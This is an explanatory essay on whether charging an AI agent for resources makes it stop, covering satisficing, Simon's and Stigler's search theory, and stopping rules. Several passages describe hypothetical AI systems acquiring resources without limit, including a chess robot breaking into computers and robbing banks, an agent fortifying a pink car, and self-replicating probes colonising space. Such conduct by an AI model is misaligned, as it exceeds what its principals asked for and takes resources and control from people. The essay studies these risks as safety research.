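# Cost-sensitive maximisers and satisficing: does charging an AI for resources make it stop?

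## What is a cost-sensitive maximiser, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A cost-sensitive maximiser is an artificial agent that pursues a goal but loses points for the resources it uses, such as time, computation, energy and money. AI safety researchers discuss it as a possible answer to an old worry that very capable machines would keep working long after anyone wanted them to. For example, someone who asks a machine to paint one car pink wants it to stop once one car is pink.

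Whether it does depends on what the designers have given it to aim at. Suppose they turn the errand into a number to push up, the count of pink cars. That number is the agent's *objective*. A *utility function*, U for short, assigns such a number to every way the world could turn out. Since the agent cannot be certain what its actions will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. For an action a that leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a), this sum is the *expected utility*:

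E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

A *maximiser* is an agent that takes the action with the highest expected utility. If U is the count of pink cars, one pink car scores 1 and a billion score a billion, and nothing in the formula singles out the first car as the one the person asked for. After each car there is some plan that yields another, and that plan beats stopping. When the existing cars run out, the agent does better by building new ones to paint. For a sufficiently capable agent the end of this road is a universe full of pink cars, probably rather small ones. AI-safety writers call that *tiling*: filling all reachable space and matter with whatever the goal rewards, or with means to it. (The word has a second use, for what Yudkowsky, in *Tiling agents theory*, describes as the theory of self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves.)

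Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that maximisers of almost any goal will pursue *resource acquisition*, the gathering of energy, matter, money, computation or influence, because having more of these usually makes a better outcome possible. His example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as it can against good players. The robot could use more computing power for its search, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to act quickly, since an agent that gets a resource early can use it for longer and keep others from it. Most resources are in space, so the robot has a reason to go there too. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, and says agents will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". Charging an agent for resources is one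 possible way to contradict them.

This argument concerns what follows from a certain kind of goal, and it has conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources or continued operation could become useful to a system that does not value them for themselves, but they say that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power. Present-day language models mostly do the job and stop. A February 2026 forum post, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, treats this as evidence against one route to endless activity, in which an agent keeps working to remove any remaining doubt about whether it has finished, but suggests that other routes, such as training on open-ended tasks, could still lead there. One reply argued that models stop because they lose track of a long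 task as it fills up their working memory, and that more capable models with the same values would maximise. Observing today's models cannot settle this, because both explanations predict that they stop.

### Three things called satisficing

The usual contrast to a maximiser is a *satisficer*. Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, introduced the word in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice", to describe how people and organisations decide when they cannot compute the best option. Writers on AI have since used it for at least three different designs, and much of the disagreement about whether satisficers are safe comes from confusing these designs.

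Satisficing, in Simon's own sense, is a way of searching. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person hunting for an apartment. The person has an aspiration level (a maximum rent, a maximum distance from work), looks at apartments in whatever order they come up, and takes the first that meets it. If nothing suitable turns up for long enough, they lower their aspirations. They never need to know which apartment in the city is best, or to rank the ones they didn't visit.

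A second design puts the threshold on expected utility. The standard example is from the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines an agent whose utility is simply the number of paperclips and whose target is 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it is content. It has no reason to build more clips or to keep counting the ones it has. (The post's main claim is less comforting: such an agent may find that the easiest way to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximiser.)

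A third design caps the utility function. The agent is still a maximiser, but clips beyond the ninth add no utility, so it maximises the expected value of min(clips, 9). Armstrong mentions this version only to set it aside as a maximiser with a bounded utility function. For the pink car, the equivalent is a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. An agent with that goal gains nothing from a second pink car, but it may still have a use for unlimited resources, because they could make it more certain that at least one car is pink.

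The difference between a threshold on expected utility and a cap on utility looks like hair-splitting until the agent has to choose between plans. One of Armstrong's readers brought up a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips. Its expected yield is ten clips, so it clears Armstrong's target comfortably, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. Set beside two duller plans, it sorts the agents like this:

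| Agent | Nine clips for certain | Ten clips with 90% confidence | The gamble | What it picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximiser of clips | 9 | 9 | 10 | The gamble |
| Threshold of 9 on expected utility | 9, acceptable | 9, acceptable | 10, acceptable | Any of the three |
| Maximiser with utility capped at 9 | 9 | 8.1 | Almost 0 | Nine for certain |

The capped agent chooses sensibly between gambles, but it scores Armstrong's ten probable clips at only 8.1, so it keeps working towards 9. The agent with the threshold accepts the ten probable clips, but it would have accepted the gamble too. Another of Armstrong's readers objected that a satisficing agent isn't well defined, because the definition doesn't specify how to choose between two plans that both meet the threshold.

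Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on a reference site with many pages about AI alignment, illustrates the same gap with the enchanted broomstick from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The broomstick has a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise, and it accepts any plan with an expected utility of 0.95 or more. It can fill the cauldron, become reasonably sure that it has, and stop. It can also flood the workshop, since that fills the cauldron too. The threshold lets the broomstick stop early but gives it no reason to prefer doing so. Charging it for water and effort would give it a reason.

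### From p to p − c

The cost-sensitive maximiser comes up in a comment under Armstrong's post. The commenter thought Armstrong had defined "satisficer" wrongly, and that a satisficer optimises with all the costs counted, including the cost of optimising and of getting the information for it. A maximiser might then have the utility function "p", where p is the number of paperclips, and a satisficer "p − c", where c is the cost of the optimisation process. The maximiser has no natural stopping point, whereas the satisficer stops when marginal reward equals marginal cost, meaning that the extra paperclips from a little more effort are worth exactly what the effort costs.

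The commenter conceded that the stopping point "could also be unbounded, but is less likely to be so". Suppose each further pink car is worth 1 and painting it always costs 0.3. Every car then leaves a profit of 0.7, so the agent never stops. Suppose instead that the agent must fetch each car from farther away, so that car number n costs 0.01 × n. The agent now stops at around the hundredth car, where the next one costs as much as it is worth. Subtracting costs therefore guarantees a stopping point only if costs grow fast enough, and the commenter gives no argument that they usually do. Even an agent that stops may do so far from where the person wanted, as when it paints about a hundred cars for someone who asked for one.

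In a more general form the agent maximises

U − λC

where C is the measured quantity that the agent pays for and λ (lambda) is the price, meaning how much goal value one unit of C costs. If C is electricity in kilowatt-hours and λ is 0.1, then ten kilowatt-hours must earn at least one pink car to be worth using. The commenter's c covered only the effort of optimising. C can be wider than that and take in elapsed time, money, raw materials or anything else that someone can measure, and a great deal hangs on which of these the designers choose. An agent that pays for its thinking and gets its steel for free has a reason to think less and no reason to use less steel.

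An ordinary maximiser already takes account of one kind of cost, but it differs from the charge in a cost-sensitive maximiser. Omohundro's chess robot favours efficient algorithms and tries to make every joule count, because a joule wasted on one thing can't be used for chess somewhere else. The robot is responding to *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative use of a resource, here judged by its own goal. It therefore puts everything it saves back into chess. Under U − λC, an agent loses score for each unit it uses, whatever the use, so it does better to leave a joule unused if that joule would not bring in enough chess. The hope for cost-sensitive agents rests on this difference.

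People disagree about whether to call such an agent a satisficer. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025), a proposal for coordinating many AI agents through incentives, does so under the heading "Simon's Satisficing". It includes the cost of computation in each agent's utility function and has the agent stop searching once the marginal gain from more planning no longer exceeds its marginal cost. A reply to the "p − c" comment, however, described satisficers of this sort as just maximisers with constraints built into their utility functions. Readers of Althaus's *In praise of maximizing* (2015) had nearly the same disagreement. One said that searching until the costs exceed the expected gains is neither satisficing nor maximising, while others classed it as one or the other. By definition, though, an agent that takes the highest available U − λC is a maximiser. Given a plan that is good enough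 and another that is very slightly better after costs, it chooses the second.

### What people hope to get from it

The label would not matter much if the agent did what people want from a satisficer. They want four things, and a design could provide only some of them.

The most obvious effect of charging an agent for resources is that it stops. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, describes an agent that has to solve a series of increasingly hard puzzles while paying for its computation. After enough solving and checking, further computation costs more than it can earn, and the agent does best by using as little as possible from then on, which might include switching itself off. If the puzzles are hard enough or the price is high enough, it gives up at once. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem*, a forum post, discusses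 why people don't spend their lives re-checking finished work. Part of the answer is that most people have several aims, and endless checking for the sake of one would keep them from pursuing the others. That is a fair explanation of people, but an agent with a single goal has no competing aims, so its designers would have to add the cost explicitly.

Another hope is that an agent satisfied with little might take little, leaving the rest of the world's energy, land and computers for other purposes. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that a satisficer might also make only modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and could end in defeat. But this reason weakens as the agent gets stronger and its chances of winning improve. Keeping C low also doesn't ensure that resources are left for others, because C measures the agent's own costs, which may be very different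 from what other people lose when the agent takes something of theirs.

A less obvious hope is that charging for resources will limit the harm from mistakes in the goal. Designers rarely manage to write down exactly what they want, so the agent pursues a *proxy*, an objective that resembles the real aim but differs from it somewhere. If the proxy for a pink car is a car that looks pink to a camera, the agent could paint the car white and shine a pink lamp on it. Kinniment worries that a powerful optimiser is likely to find such flaws and magnify their consequences. An agent that settles for an early, adequate plan is less likely to reach the strange plan that scores highest because of a flaw. This is the appeal of *mild optimisation*, pursuing a goal without searching for extreme solutions. Kinniment suggests that charging for thinking could bring it about, since an agent charged for every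 plan it examines does best to settle for one above a certain standard. Kinniment is tentative about this and does not expect a straightforward version to produce stable mildness in real agents. Some charges could also encourage the agent to exploit a flaw. White paint may well be cheaper than pink, in which case a charge for paint makes the trick with the lamp more attractive.

The last hope is that the agent will need little computation to run. This was close to Simon's original concern, since people satisfice when finding the optimum would take more calculation than they can manage. It is also the benefit that engineers can already pursue. Kinniment points to Alex Graves's method, *adaptive computation time*. It gives a neural network an output that sets the probability that it will go on computing, and training penalises the network for the time it takes.

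## Is satisficing just maximising with the cost of searching counted?

The comment under Armstrong's post says that a satisficer is an optimiser who counts the cost of optimising. Economists made the same reply to Herbert Simon fifty years earlier. If they were right, a designer could make a satisficer by charging a maximiser for searching. In one simple case the two agents do behave identically, and the proof takes a few lines. That doesn't settle whether they are the same agent, which affects what a machine would do once its circumstances change.

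### Simon's seller and Stigler's buyer

Simon's doubts about maximising began in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The two department heads agreed on the aims but kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have balanced the benefit of the last dollar spent on upkeep against that of the last dollar spent on supervision. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon recalls concluding that they didn't do so because "intellectually, they couldn't". Nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either achieved, and the two men didn't agree on what a playground was for.

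Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) replaces such sums with a procedure that requires much less calculation. Like the apartment hunter, the chooser takes the first option that meets an aspiration level, but the level can also rise when good options are easy to find. Simon tested how much work this saves on two chess positions. There are about 10^24 legal ways to play sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he had to examine fewer than a hundred lines of play in each position.

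One could object that a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon's first answer was that the seller may never have both offers at once, because offers can arrive one after another and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the same kind of problem from the buyer's side. In February 1959, Chicago dealers were asking from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet, and a buyer who wanted the lowest price had to spend time visiting them. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) gives a simpler example in which half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. The expected lowest price falls to $2.25 with two visits, $2.125 with three and $2.0625 with four, so each extra visit saves half as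 much as the one before. If a visit takes ten cents' worth of the buyer's time, it is worth making three visits but not a fourth, because the third saves 12.5 cents on average and the fourth only 6.25 cents.

Stigler's general rule is to search until the cost of searching equals its expected marginal return. On his account, a buyer who skips the fourth seller has found the best deal available once the buyer's time is counted, even though the buyer may seem to have settled for good enough.

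### The stopping rule

Stigler's figures are for a fixed number of visits, but a buyer who hears $2 from the first seller has no reason to visit a second. A better rule takes account of the prices found so far. Mathematicians call the problem of finding the best such rule the house-selling problem, and Ferguson's textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* proves the solution. In an appendix to *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment applied the same model to an AI searching for a plan, as part of the proposal to make AI milder by charging it for thinking.

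Suppose an agent examines plans one at a time. Each plan has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and examining a plan costs c. The agent can stop at any time and carry out the best plan it has found, whose value is x.

The next plan has a probability of 1 − x of being better than x. If it is better, it can lie anywhere between x and 1, so the average improvement is (1 − x)/2. If it is worse, the agent still has x and has lost only the fee. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore

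(1 − x) × (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2

The draw is worth making if this is more than c. The agent should stop once (1 − x)²/2 is no more than c, which means once

x ≥ 1 − √(2c)

This calculation looks only one draw ahead, but if one more draw isn't worthwhile, several more aren't either. The best plan so far can only improve, so no later draw has a larger expected gain than the next one, and each draw costs the same.

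If c is 0.02, the threshold is 1 − √0.04, or 0.8. One plan in five is at least that good, so the agent examines five plans on average, at an average total cost of 0.1. The plan it accepts is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1, so its average value is 0.9, or 0.8 after subtracting the search cost.

This equals the threshold because, as Ferguson explains, an agent that turns down an offer is in the same position as one just starting out. It should accept an offer exactly when the offer is worth at least as much as a fresh search, which here is worth 0.8. Ferguson also shows that the rule stays the same whether or not the agent can go back to an earlier offer. The agent would never choose to go back, because it would already have accepted any offer worth going back to.

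The price of a draw changes the search as follows:

| Cost per draw | Threshold | Average number of draws | Average value of accepted plan | Average value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

At a cost of 0.5, an agent with nothing in hand has an expected net gain of zero from examining a plan, and at any higher cost it does better not to start. As the cost approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1. If searching is free, the agent never stops, because its chance of finding a plan worth exactly 1 is zero. Dividing the cost by 100 only multiplies the number of plans the agent examines by ten.

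Other distributions of values have thresholds too. Ferguson proves that if the values have a finite variance, then for any positive cost there is exactly one threshold, the point at which the expected gain from another draw equals its cost. Some condition like this is needed, because an agent might believe that a few rare plans are so valuable that the average value of a plan is infinite. The expected gain from another draw would then always be infinite, and no finite cost would stop the search.

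Within the model, though, Stigler's view is correct. A maximiser charged 0.02 for each plan it examines accepts exactly the same plans as a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them.

### Who works out the threshold?

Simon had made this argument himself, six years before Stigler. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he imagines someone who sets a new acceptance price for a house every day and has a last day on which the house is certain to sell at some low price. The best price to insist on today is whatever the seller can expect to get by turning today's offers down, so one can start from the last day and work backwards. (Simon's lecture dates this example to his 1956 paper, but it is in the earlier one.)

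Simon denied that real sellers do anything of the sort. They would need almost complete information about the offers they would get on every later day. A seller without it starts high, sees what people offer, and adjusts the price until someone meets it, "without ever making probability calculations". Simon grants that if payoffs and the costs of search were measurable in the same units, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But people and animals generally don't know these costs, and he thought satisficing useful for that reason. In the lecture he complains that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle" of utility maximisation. Stigler had noticed the difficulty, writing that a buyer who is entirely new to a market has no idea how much prices vary and so no idea how much searching is rational. He left that problem to others, adding that buyers usually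 have some general knowledge of the market.

The numbers from the stopping rule give some idea of how much this ignorance costs. An agent that accepts the first plan worth at least t ends up, on average, with

(1 + t)/2 − c/(1 − t)

The first term is the average value of the plan the agent accepts, and the second is the cost of finding it. With c at 0.02, any threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the agent with at least 0.75, compared with 0.8 for the best threshold. A satisficer that sets its threshold roughly does nearly as well as an agent that calculates the best one, and does better if the calculation costs more than 0.05. Aiming too high is a worse mistake than aiming too low. An agent that insists on 0.98 examines fifty plans on average, at a total cost of 1.0, and ends up slightly worse off than if it had never searched. Lowering the aspiration level when nothing suitable turns up protects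 against this. Simon allowed that, in the long run, adjusting aspirations might even be equivalent to optimal search.

Someone determined to maximise could answer that the agent should also count the cost of working out the threshold. But deciding how much effort to put into that is another problem with its own costs, and so on without end. The philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) illustrates this with toothpaste in *Rationality within Reason*. One could try different brands until trying another is no longer worth the trouble. But he points out that finding that moment may take information, such as the chance of coming across a better brand, that is not worth gathering for toothpaste. One could settle for a roughly right moment to stop, but that is satisficing about when to stop. An outsider can still describe an agent's behaviour as optimal, but the agent cannot reach optimal behaviour by calculating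 at every level. At some point it must stop without having worked out that stopping there is best.

The computer scientists Othar Hansson and Andrew Mayer found a paradox in the same area. They studied programs that search for a path from a starting position to a goal, as in a sliding-tile puzzle, and proposed counting computing time as part of a solution's quality. They give the example of a general with two colonels. One can produce a brilliant and safe battle plan in three days, and the other can produce a somewhat risky one in under three hours. If both plans already existed, the general would almost certainly choose the first. But he has to choose between the planners, and when time is short he may have to choose the faster one.

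*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, by Hansson and Mayer, shows that no program can guarantee the best solution when its own computing time is counted. The best conceivable solution would come from a program that examined only the steps along the best path, since examining anything else wastes time. But that program could not know that there was no shorter path. To find out, it would have to look elsewhere, and the extra time would make its solution worse than the best. Unlimited computing power doesn't help as long as the agent prefers to use less of it. Hansson and Mayer also consider an agent that doesn't mind how much it computes, but they refuse to call it a problem-solver, because it would accept a program that never finished.

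The paradox rules out a guarantee of the best result, which the stopping rule doesn't provide anyway. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 may turn down a plan worth 0.79 and then draw ten worse ones. Its rule is only the best on average, given known odds. Hansson and Mayer draw much the same lesson and recommend programs that aim for the highest expected utility. This deals with the paradox but not the regress, because the agent still has to spend effort learning the odds.

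In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review more than sixty years of work in economics, psychology and management, and distinguish two traditions. Some researchers study decisions under risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. They model satisficing with the tools of conventional economics, and it typically does worse than optimising. Others study decisions under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. They often work out satisficing strategies from observation, and these strategies can be highly effective. The agent that draws plans from 0 to 1 faces risk, since it knows the whole distribution before it begins. This makes the equivalence easy to prove, but limits how far it generalises.

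Some evidence suggests that the two theories predict different behaviour outside such models. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) built a model of satisficers who misjudge complex options more than simple ones, and tested it on hundreds of millions of chess moves by highly experienced players. The moves fitted the predictions of satisficing, including some that conflict with models based on maximising. The players were human, so a machine built to calculate its own stopping point could behave differently.

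### Leaving the calculation to the designer

The regress arises because the same agent has to make the choice and decide how much to think about it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian propose dividing these jobs. They begin by rejecting other standards. No agent can always take the best action at every instant, because working out the best action takes time. An agent that eventually finds the best action isn't much use, because it may be far too slow. A chess program, for example, might find the right move but take 10^50 times too long. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation taken into account, which is Stigler's rule applied to thinking. Russell and Subramanian reply that deciding which thoughts are worth having also takes thought, and is often harder than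 the original problem.

Their own standard is *bounded optimality*, and it applies to programs. A designer has a machine M, which can run any program l in a set L, and an environment E in which the machine will work. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on that machine in that environment. The bounded-optimal program is the one that makes this as large as possible:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L

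The formula has no separate term for computing time, because a program that computes for too long acts too late, which already lowers its V. The program doesn't have to account for computing time or calculate a threshold itself, because the designer has done that beforehand. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrate this with an automated mail-sorting facility.

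For the agent that is charged 0.02 for each plan it draws, a designer could calculate the best threshold once, 0.8, and build it in. The agent would then take the first plan worth at least 0.8, as Simon's satisficer would, even though its designer had maximised. Russell and Subramanian criticise Simon's approach on the grounds that people had calculated the best aspiration levels for certain problems while keeping the rest of the agent's design fixed, although the best program for a machine might not search in that way at all.

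Designers also have limited time and can be wrong about the environment, so they face the same regress, but they can do their thinking before the machine has to act. It also matters whether the designer or the machine sets the threshold, which the proof of equivalence does not show. Suppose computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, so that a draw costs 0.0002. A cost-sensitive maximiser that calculates its own threshold will raise it from 0.8 to 0.98 and examine fifty plans on average instead of five. A machine with a built-in threshold of 0.8, which behaved identically before the price changed, will still accept the first plan worth at least 0.8. It is no longer the best design for its circumstances, but someone who wanted an agent that stays content with little would probably prefer it.

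### Turning down the better option

Philosophers have mostly asked what reason anyone could have for taking less than the best. In Schmidtz's account, satisficers and economists' optimisers stop searching for different reasons. A satisficer walking along a cafeteria counter takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser stops when the expected benefit of looking further falls below the cost of looking. They might pick the same meal, but they would need different information to choose it.

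Schmidtz thinks satisficing is often rational because people have other things to do, which is also why they don't keep re-checking finished work. Someone who wants life as a whole to go as well as possible will settle for good enough in most parts of it. He describes a man who listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had 85% of them. The first house he looked at scored 85%, so he bought it and stayed. Setting a threshold like this works best for people who know exactly what they want. Others usually do better to set a time limit and choose the option they like best among those they find in that time.

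Schmidtz argues that satisficing stops being rational when a better option is already available. Suppose a seller has offers of $200,000 and $210,000, finds both satisfactory, and prefers the larger. Being satisfactory can't be a reason to choose the smaller offer, because the larger one is satisfactory too. The philosopher Michael Slote had argued that choosing the inferior option could still be rational. Schmidtz holds that satisficing needs a further justification, such as the time it saves for other things. He also distinguishes satisficing from modesty, since someone whose goal is to be a millionaire by thirty may be a satisficer with a very high threshold. A machine could also be a satisficer of this kind.

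Schmidtz borrows from John Pollock the story of an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that improves forever, and fast enough that waiting one more day is always worthwhile. No day is the best day to drink it, so someone who keeps taking the better option never does. To drink the wine, the immortal has to pick a day even though every later day would be better. If waiting carried a charge that eventually grew larger than the daily improvement, there would be a best day, and a maximiser would drink the wine.

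In *How to think about satisficing*, the philosopher Chris Tucker (2016) leaves out search by considering only agents who know exactly what their options are and how they rank. He describes two people who choose less than the best. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but turns down the better option because it conflicts with something else she cares about, such as not violating someone's rights. Tucker calls this *motivated submaximization*. Suzy aims at a certain amount of the good for its own sake, and takes an option that provides it even though she has nothing against the better one. Only Suzy is a satisficer in Tucker's sense, and he thinks nearly all supposed defences of satisficing are defences of people like Mary.

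By this test, a cost-sensitive maximiser is like Mary. It wants as much U as it can get, and gives up the last portion only because of λC. If someone sets λ to zero, or the agent finds a way to get the same things without being charged, it no longer has a reason to hold back. Suzy would behave as before, because no charge was restraining her.

The usual objection to Suzy is that she behaves irrationally, because there is a reason to choose the better option and she needs an opposing reason to pass it up. Tucker accepts that there is a reason to choose the better option but disputes that she needs an opposing reason to decline it. He argues that some reasons make it acceptable to choose a thing without making it wrong to refuse. On the view he sketches, people ought to take the improvements they need to live well, unless there is a reason not to, and may take or leave any further improvement.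 He doesn't claim to have shown that satisficing is ever appropriate, and he concludes that there are currently no good arguments either way.

The equivalence also covers less of an agent's behaviour than its name suggests, because the cost C in Kinniment's appendix counts only the computation that the agent uses to look for a plan. It leaves out the resources that the agent uses to carry out the plan. Suppose that an agent with a threshold of 0.8 is looking for a way to get a car painted pink. Its third plan is to buy a tin of paint, worth 0.75, and its fourth is to take over a paint factory, worth 0.93. The agent follows the rule by rejecting the tin, accepting the factory and ending its search. C is 0.08 for the four plans examined, and it doesn't include any of the resources needed to take over the factory.

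## When does a cost make an agent stop acquiring resources?

Suppose the designers widen the charge to cover everything the agent uses, including the paint factory as well as the thinking that led to it. The agent now has a reason to stop acquiring resources. Whether it stops depends on how much each further unit would add to its goal, compared with the charge for that unit.

Even an agent that wants only one pink car can keep finding uses for more resources, because it can never be quite sure that it has one. Arbital's writers point out that the agent prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with a probability of 0.999. If there is always another plan that uses one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule) and makes success slightly more likely, the agent will use all the energy it can reach. It could also use energy to guard the car. *Can the AI be satisfied to the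 point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that wants one car to be red and builds defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth much less than the one before. Bostrom says the agent could still go on acquiring resources for ever if doing so had no relevant cost to it, a condition that no longer holds once resources have a price.

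### Paying for certainty

Suppose an agent that uses R units of resources succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−kR)

where k measures how effective the resources are. If k is 1, each unit removes about 63% of whatever chance of failure remains. Success is worth V, and each unit costs λ, so the agent maximises

V(1 − e^(−kR)) − λR

At any point, a little more of the resource adds value at a rate of Vk·e^(−kR) per unit. The agent carries on while this is more than λ and stops when the two are equal, which happens at

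R = ln(Vk/λ)/k

If even the first unit is worth less than its price, meaning that Vk is less than λ, the agent does nothing.

If V and k are both 1 and the price is one millionth per unit, the agent stops at 13.8 units, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure left. It stops at 20.7 units if the price is a thousand times lower, and never stops if there is no price. Almost any price therefore greatly changes how much this agent acquires, and the designers don't have to get it exactly right. In Arbital's comparison, going from 0.999 to 0.9999 takes another 2.3 units and adds 0.0009 to the expected utility. At a price of one millionth, those units cost only 0.0000023, so the agent acquires them. At a price of one thousandth, they cost 0.0023, so it settles for 0.999.

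The result is less reassuring if near-certainty takes more resources. Suppose R units leave a 1/(1 + R) chance of failure, so that nine units give a 90% chance of success and 99 units give 99%. If V = 1, the agent stops at R = 1/√λ − 1.

| Price of a unit | Units used if the chance of failure is e^(−R) | Units used if the chance of failure is 1/(1 + R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 999 |
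| 0.000000001 | 20.7 | About 31,600 |

An agent can also use many resources when each unit does little. If k is 0.001 in the original formula, the agent uses about 6,900 units at a price of one millionth per unit.

For every curve, the agent's expected resource use has a limit, provided that success is worth no more than V and the agent is charged λ for every unit. The agent can always score at least zero by using nothing, so it will never choose a plan with an expected cost above V. Its expected use therefore can't exceed V/λ, which is a million units if V is 1 and λ is one millionth. But this limits only the average. A plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of using a trillion units has an expected use of only a thousand, and the agent would accept it for an expected gain of slightly more than 0.001.

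Armstrong and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein rely on a limit of this kind in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They propose an agent that maximises its goal minus a multiple of its impact on the world. They want the goal to have an upper bound that the agent can get close to without much difficulty, because otherwise the agent might accept a huge penalty in exchange for a huge gain.

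### Goals that never run out

An agent that wants as many pink cars as possible has no such bound. Suppose each unit of resources always produces cars worth w and always costs λ. The agent's score is then

(w − λ)R

If a unit is worth w to the agent and costs 1.1w, the agent would lose 0.1w on each one, so it acquires none. If a unit costs 0.9w, the agent gains 0.1w on each one and takes every unit it can reach. The price determines whether this agent starts acquiring units but not when it stops, so no price in between would make it stop after a hundred.

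An AI might have both limited and unlimited goals. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast a diver's need for oxygen, which ends once there is enough, with the wish to make the world better, which doesn't. Someone with both has preferences that nothing can fully satisfy, and they expect a powerful AI with many complicated goals to have at least one that is unlimited. With a price on resources, an unlimited goal has an effect only if it is worth more than λ per unit. At a price of one millionth, a side interest worth a ten-millionth per unit has no effect, but one worth a hundred-thousandth still leads the AI to consume everything, and the designers may not know that the AI has it.

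When returns increase with scale, there may be no resource cost at which an agent chooses a moderate plan. Suppose the designers want four cars painted, and the agent can either paint four by hand with 10 units of resources or build a factory and paint a hundred with 100 units. The agent will do neither if a unit costs more than one car is worth, and will build the factory if a unit costs less. Painting by hand covers its costs only when a unit costs less than 0.4 of a car, and by then the factory makes a profit of more than 60 cars.

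Machine learning researchers know this problem from training neural networks, where they often add a weighted penalty to the quantity that training minimises. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example. The aim is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The right answer is π/6, but no value of c gives that answer if a penalty of c times sin x replaces the limit. For any c below 1, the best x is π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For any c above 1, the best x is 0, which stays within the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. In general, a fixed weight can miss good compromises where the curve of possible trade-offs is not convex, and Ramirez and colleagues note that checking the curve's shape would mean solving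 the original problem first.

Rising costs can give an unlimited goal a stopping point. If the nth unit costs nλ, an agent that gains w from every unit stops at w/λ units. The agent that had to fetch each car from farther away stopped for this reason. Its resource use is much more sensitive to λ than that of the agent with one car to paint, because it uses a thousand times as many units when λ is a thousand times lower.

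Costs may rise without the designers' involvement, as when the agent uses the nearest ore first or bids up the price of steel. The designers could also make the charge itself rise, so that the thousandth unit costs more than the first however easy it was to get. The built-in rise is safer because the world's costs can also fall. Bostrom expects the cost of getting resources from space to drop sharply as technology matures. If that cost continues to fall, an agent may find it worthwhile to keep expanding even though each new resource is worth much less to it than the last.

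### Resources that produce more resources

Bostrom expects such low costs because machines could copy themselves. An agent would only have to build and launch one self-reproducing probe, and its descendants could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, so the cost of the millionth star system would be close to zero. *Eternity in six hours*, a paper by Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, argues that a civilisation could send many replicating probes to great distances using amounts of time, money and energy that are small on an astronomical scale.

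Suppose an agent pays 1 for each unit of machinery it buys, and each unit adds only 0.01 to its goal. Machinery bought for direct use then costs a hundred times what it is worth. But suppose the machinery can copy itself, so that the stock doubles every month, and the agent pays only for the units it buys.

| Months of growth | Units | Value to the agent | Net score if it pays only for the unit it bought | Net score if it pays for every unit |
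|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 7 | 128 | 1.28 | 0.28 | −126.72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.24 | 9.24 | About −1,014 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 10,486 | About 10,485 | About −1,038,000 |

After seven months the single purchase has paid for itself, and each later month adds more than all the earlier ones together. Raising the price does little to stop the agent. At a thousand times the price, it waits seventeen months instead of seven. If it must pay for every unit, even those its machines build, it never starts acquiring them.

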